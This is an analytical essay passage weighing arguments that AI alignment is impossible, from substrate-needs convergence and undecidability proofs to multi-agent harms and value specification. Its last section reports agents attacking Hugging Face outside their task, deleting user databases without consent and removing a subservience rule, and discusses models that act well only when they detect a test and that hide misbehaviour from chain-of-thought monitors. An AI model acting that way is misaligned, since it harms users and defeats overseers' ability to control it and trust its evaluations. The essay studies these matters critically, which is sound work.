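The last of the five arguments grants that developers might align a system at first, and holds that it would not stay safe. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed it, and Remmelt Ellen has explained and defended it in online forums. They call it substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that a machine is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the claim to AI systems that form self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which could build and repair all their own parts without people. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

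1. Such a system consists of many parts, and these change as machines wear out, make replacements and learn new code.
2. The parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, most of which nobody intends or keeps track of.
3. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or to multiply, so those parts become more common.
4. No control system can detect and correct all such effects.
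5. Machines need different conditions from living things, so over time they will change the environment until people cannot survive in it.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* distinguishes Landry's argument from the more familiar worry that an AI system might seek power or resources because these are useful for almost any goal. In Landry's argument, selection acts on the system's parts from outside, whatever the system is trying to do, so giving it good goals is not enough. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, states the strongest form of the conclusion, that any use of artificial general intelligence will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

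Something like the first three steps has happened before. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to change the atmosphere by giving off oxygen as waste, and the oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them. The bacteria had no goals. But some of the older kinds of organism survived and still live in mud and in animals' guts, so the example is better evidence for the mechanism than for the certainty of extinction.

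Ellen answered several objections in discussions of *The Control Problem*. One critic asked why the conclusion was logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the argument is about unplanned side effects, not what robots might plan, and that even if some machines left, others would remain. Another objection was that good enough error correction would stop the system from drifting. Ellen thinks this underestimates what error correction involves in practice. It can keep stored code intact, but it does not by itself control what the hardware does to the air and water. He also argues that self-restraint would work only if virtually all the machines practiced it.

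These replies show that the danger is harder to remove than some critics assumed, but that is not enough to establish step 4, because correction only has to be faster than the growth it opposes. Suppose that parts with a harmful side effect multiply 3% faster than others in each cycle of replacement, and that the system finds and removes 5% of them each time. Their share shrinks, because 1.03 × 0.95 is about 0.98. If the system removes only 2%, their share grows by just under 1% a cycle, which multiplies it more than 10,000 times over 1,000 cycles if nothing else limits it. Which outcome occurs depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

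Landry and Ellen could answer that some effects are undetectable, so their rate of removal is zero. That is plausible for small effects, but an effect has to become large before it makes the Earth uninhabitable, and a change in the atmosphere is easy to measure long before it is fatal. People might have lost the power to stop the change by the time they detect it. That is a serious possibility, but it depends on how they built the system and what control they kept, so it does not follow from the theory alone.

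Ellen has stopped calling the argument a proof and now refers to "formal reasoning". *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an outsider's summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is correct, although its author became less sceptical after studying it. The argument applies to AI of any design, including language models, but only if the AI is self-sufficient. Current systems are far from that, since people still mine the metals, make the chips and maintain the power stations. Landry and Ellen advise never building a system that could do without us, and a substantial risk of the outcome they describe would be reason enough to follow that advice.

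## Does the record of the older arguments count against claims that alignment is impossible?

Arguments that machines could never learn grammar, judge what is relevant or infer the best explanation have a poor record, which gives good reasons to distrust certain kinds of premise. The record is a weaker guide to whether alignment will succeed, because the older arguments were mostly about what machines could do, while arguments that alignment is impossible are about whether anyone can keep machines from doing harm.

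### Questions to put to an impossibility claim

The older arguments tended to go wrong in the same few places. Some assumed a particular design without mentioning it, as when people took a limit of the perceptron for a limit of all neural networks. Others demanded perfection, as Landgrebe and Smith did in wanting self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Several would have ruled out human beings too, as Lucas's argument does if it requires a reasoner to know that its own reasoning is consistent. Anyone who meets a new impossibility claim can therefore ask:

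1. Does it depend on a design, or a way of using the system, that developers could change?
2. Does it show only that nobody can do the thing perfectly, in every case and with certainty?
3. Would the same reasoning apply to people, who manage well enough anyway?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the theorem or argument may still be sound, but less follows from it than its conclusion suggests.

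### A system that defies its verifier

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) adapt Turing's halting problem proof to alignment. They imagine a system that checks its own code with a built-in copy of a supposedly perfect verifier, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so the verdict is wrong either way.

On the first question, redesigning the verifier doesn't help, because the theorem covers every verifier, but developers can choose which systems to build. Gumbau Mezquita stresses that safety depends on what a system does and not on its source code, but a programmer can still write code whose behaviour is easy to prove, as with the water heater. Melo's team suggest systems that must stop within about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take two weeks on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. They also suggest allowing only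 about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

The theorem also requires the verifier to be right about every system, including one written to defeat it, and never to output "don't know".

People can also defy predictions about their behaviour. If you tell a stubborn friend that she will order the fish, she can order the pasta, so nobody can announce correct predictions about everyone's behaviour. Hospitals still hire nurses without such predictions. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that no AI system can verify every truth. It describes AI systems as limited "in ways similar to humans" and adds that they may still discover things that people have not.

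The answer to all three questions is yes, at least in part. The theorem rules out a universal verifier, but nobody needs one to build a single trustworthy system.

### Well-behaved systems and harmful crowds

Großmann's case against relying on alignment is only partly mathematical. The theorems support the claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but a separate argument grants that developers have aligned each system and asks what happens when many of them work together. Großmann argues as follows:

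1. Developers align a single system, or a single group of systems.
2. Once deployed, these systems interact with one another and with people and institutions.
3. Parts that behave well can form a whole that behaves badly.
4. So aligning every system does not make society safe, and aligning whole groups only moves the problem up a level.

An assistant that helps someone write an objection to a planning application does no harm, but if thousands of assistants do the same, they may overwhelm an office that relied on such letters taking effort to write. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were worse by ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies established that the individual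 agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The argument does well on the first question because it applies to agents of any design. But people can change the agents' surroundings. For example, the planning office could limit the number of letters or charge a small fee.

On the second question, Großmann argues effectively against the hope of solving alignment once and for all, but does not show that the harm must be large or that nobody can keep it within bounds. Großmann accepts that many uses don't need perfect behaviour, but replies that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

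The third question limits the conclusion further, because people who each follow the rules can still cause harm together, as when law-abiding fishermen empty a sea. Human societies have always had this problem and handle it, imperfectly, with rules, monitoring and penalties. Großmann recommends much the same for AI. The comparison is less reassuring if machines act faster than institutions can adapt. But how much faster they act has to be measured, and a general argument about crowds can't settle it. So the argument shows that aligned models are not enough for a safe society, but not that a safe society with AI is impossible.

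### Why safety claims are harder to refute

A single machine that does X refutes the claim that no machine can do X. No single success can refute the claim that AI systems will always go wrong eventually, because even after a system has behaved well for ten years, someone who expects it to fail can say that it hasn't failed yet. The older arguments therefore have a poor record partly because of their form, and claims that alignment is impossible would go unrefuted for longer even if they were false.

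Many claims that alignment is impossible would be easier to test if they included a number. For example, a long enough record of ordinary use could refute the claim that no developer can keep serious failures below one in a million tasks.

Rare failures also matter more for safety than for ability. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and a proof checker can discard the other 999, the model can prove the theorem. But if an agent wipes a company's database after handling 999 tasks well, those successes don't show that it is safe. Großmann adds that a self-copying system could spread a single fault, and that competition may favour behaviour that gets results at the expense of alignment.

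How much this matters depends on whether people can repair the damage. A company can restore a database from a backup, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and a 0.1% chance of one each year would come to about 9.5% over a century. A standard close to perfection may therefore be the right one for safety, which makes the second question less damaging to arguments about it. But those arguments still have to show that nobody can get the failure rate below the level we need, not just that the rate will never be zero.

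The third question also loses some of its force. Brains show that a physical system can be intelligent, so any argument that no physical system can be intelligent must be wrong. Human cooperation is much weaker evidence that people could align an agent far more capable than they are. People mostly cooperate with others of roughly equal power, under enforceable laws. Parents look after babies who cannot control them, but evolution shaped parents to do so over millions of years, and some still fail. Governments are far more powerful than any citizen, and their record of serving citizens is mixed. Pointing to people is therefore a good reply to an argument which implies that no agent can be trusted, such as Arvan's argument about finite testing, but a poor reply to one that depends on the gap in ability.

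### Flight, perpetual motion and a forest

Whether the record looks encouraging also depends on what we compare alignment with. Sceptics wrongly doubted that heavier-than-air machines could fly and that computers could play excellent chess. But inventors also spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible. Some people who think lasting control of AI is impossible prefer the comparison with perpetual motion.

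Comparing alignment to perpetual motion or to flight is not evidence until someone explains why the comparison fits. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, which they have tested in countless other ways. Nobody has found a comparable law that alignment would violate. Birds, however, had already shown that flight was possible, and aviation pioneers could learn from crashes that killed only a few people. If the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system left no chance to try again, developers could not learn from it in the same way.

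Arrow's theorem is different again, because it rules out a combination of conditions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares the conditions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting doesn't open the lock, but people can turn a dial by changing a condition. In the mid-1990s, for example, the US Forest Service had to plan the use of land where a company proposed to extract oil and gas, and it had to consult the company, local industries and government bodies, which disagreed.

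Arrow's theorem doesn't necessarily rule out a fair choice here, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order, and the legal process put the plans in a natural order. If that order ran from the least drilling to the most, and everyone preferred plans closer to their own favourite, majority voting would give a consistent result with an odd number of voters. The Forest Service could make the number odd by counting its own vote twice. It also needed only a plan that the others would accept as fair enough not to challenge, so its procedure didn't have to meet all of Arrow's conditions.

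Freeborn and colleagues contrast this with John Bell's theorem in physics, whose assumptions are much harder to give up. Roughly, Bell proved that no theory can match the predictions of quantum mechanics if its particles have definite hidden properties and distant events cannot influence one another instantly. Yet *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) notes that Bell's original paper first explained why earlier theorems had failed to rule out hidden properties. The same field produced both failed and lasting impossibility results, and physicists could tell them apart only by examining their premises.

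Most theorems about alignment are more like Arrow's theorem than like the conservation of energy, because developers can usually drop one of the conditions, such as the requirement to reach a verdict on every program. Dropping a condition helps only if they can do without it, and someone who wants to prevent an irreversible disaster can do without fewer conditions than the Forest Service could.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues that the burden of proof should fall on AI researchers, because aligning a system requires predicting some of its behaviour, and this may be impossible for a system flexible enough to run any program. It concedes that the same theorems do not stop anyone from building a reliable calculator. Similarly, a spectator who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still be sure that it will be legal. It is reasonable to require developers to show that a dangerous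 system is safe before they release it, but if they fail, that doesn't prove that nobody could.

People also remember failed impossibility claims more readily than correct ones, because the failures make better stories. A correct claim becomes a line in a textbook or just stops people from trying. Suppose that 80 of 100 such claims were true, and that people remember half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. They will remember ten false claims and eight true ones, and conclude that more than half of such claims fail. Nobody has a complete list of impossibility claims, so we can't use a count of famous failures to estimate how likely the next claim is to be false.

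### Positions that retreat

Counting failures is also difficult because people often revise a criticized position instead of giving it up. In the 1990s, many philosophers and scientists argued that thinking depends on having a body, and that the computational theory of mind was therefore wrong. Müller (2013), in *20 years after the embodied mind*, argues that the theory was still thriving two decades later because its defenders found ways to "retreat and regroup". Some claimed only that conscious decisions follow rules. Others stopped saying that the mind computes with meaningful symbols, but still held that the right computation is enough for thought.

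Müller separates three claims that the critics had treated as one. He accepts that human thinking is bound up with the body, and that using the body cleverly is often a good way to build a robot. He considers the third claim, that nothing can think without a body, probably false. The claims are logically independent, so evidence for the first two does not establish the third.

Sceptics about AI have also changed their arguments. Landgrebe and Smith still hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they call language models "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if people carefully review the output. They now put much of their effort into disputing benchmarks. For instance, they point out that leading models solved over 70% of the tasks in one software test but only about 23% in its successor, which used private code less likely to be in the training data.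 They admit that the newer tasks were also harder.

Müller warns against two mistakes, and both have counterparts in the debate about alignment. The first was to conclude that AI would fail because one theory of the mind was false. Inferring that alignment is impossible because there is no guarantee of it is the same mistake. The second was to conclude that AI would succeed because that argument against it failed. Refuting every proof that alignment is impossible would likewise not show that anyone will manage to align a powerful system.

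### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

AI's methods have already changed since one early worry about alignment was raised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay about a genie that you ask to get your mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but if you add those conditions, there will be others you forgot. His colleague Nate Soares made the same point in 2017 with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

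Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have weakened this worry. GPT-4 usually follows the intention behind an instruction, and it can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Anyone can ask it for a judgement, so developers might soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". According to Barnett, MIRI expected that it would be hard both to specify what people value and to get an AI system to pursue it, but specifying it has turned out to be easier than expected. He does not claim that MIRI thought an advanced AI would fail to understand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

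MIRI's defenders reply that the difficulty was always getting a system to act on the right values, not getting it to understand them. On this view, the complexity of values still matters because developers have more to get right when they try to make a system pursue them.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports both sides. It describes writing out people's intentions for a machine as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", which shows that specification was a serious concern. But it warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals might not adopt them. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, for instance, and still use contraception. The agenda also suggests learning values from data, much as a program learns to recognise cats. The word "impossible" applied to writing the rules by hand, and Barnett concludes that the complexity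 of values shows mainly that machines have to learn them.

Writing down human values was a real difficulty, and training on text has removed much of it. The remaining difficulty is whether a model will act on what it has learned. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early. They were wrong about the order of events, but this does not refute their worry about motives.

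Barnett's proposal also has a weakness, because a judge that is right about ordinary questions may be unreliable when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge rates most highly. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training a model harder against an imperfect substitute for the real goal first improved the results and then made them worse. In a separate post, Barnett says that success with GPT-4 does not immediately imply that AI smarter than people will be easy to align, though he thinks it is significant evidence.

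Yudkowsky claims that current techniques are not good enough even to get a very powerful AI system not to kill everyone. He does not demand perfection or claim that alignment is impossible in principle. The three questions are of little use against his claim because it depends on how well particular methods work.

### Not yet achieved, or impossible?

Developers have not yet made their models reliably aligned. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on a task attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR classed this as a misalignment incident. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted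 files and whole databases without its users' consent.

OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework in September. Forlini reports that the first six included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient" (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). A month later, Forlini reported that the company had rated two further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

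These incidents show that particular models failed under particular conditions. To show that alignment is impossible, someone would also have to explain why no change of method could prevent such failures. So far, the failure rates have both risen and fallen from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. It then built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, attacked unauthorized targets in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

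That is real progress on the test, but a measured rate of zero does not mean the behaviour never happens. If a test had 100 independent runs and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

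Reassuring results may also not hold for a new model. Developers had been able to catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Astra also mentions more often that it may be being tested. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

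A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be a crude version of the system Melo's team imagined, which contains its own verifier and defies it. It would need only some sign that a test is under way, not the verifier's code. Nobody has shown that Astra behaves like this, but its test scores alone cannot rule it out. OpenAI now monitors everything its most capable models do inside the company, and a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. If a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary work, the monitoring is more informative than the evaluation.
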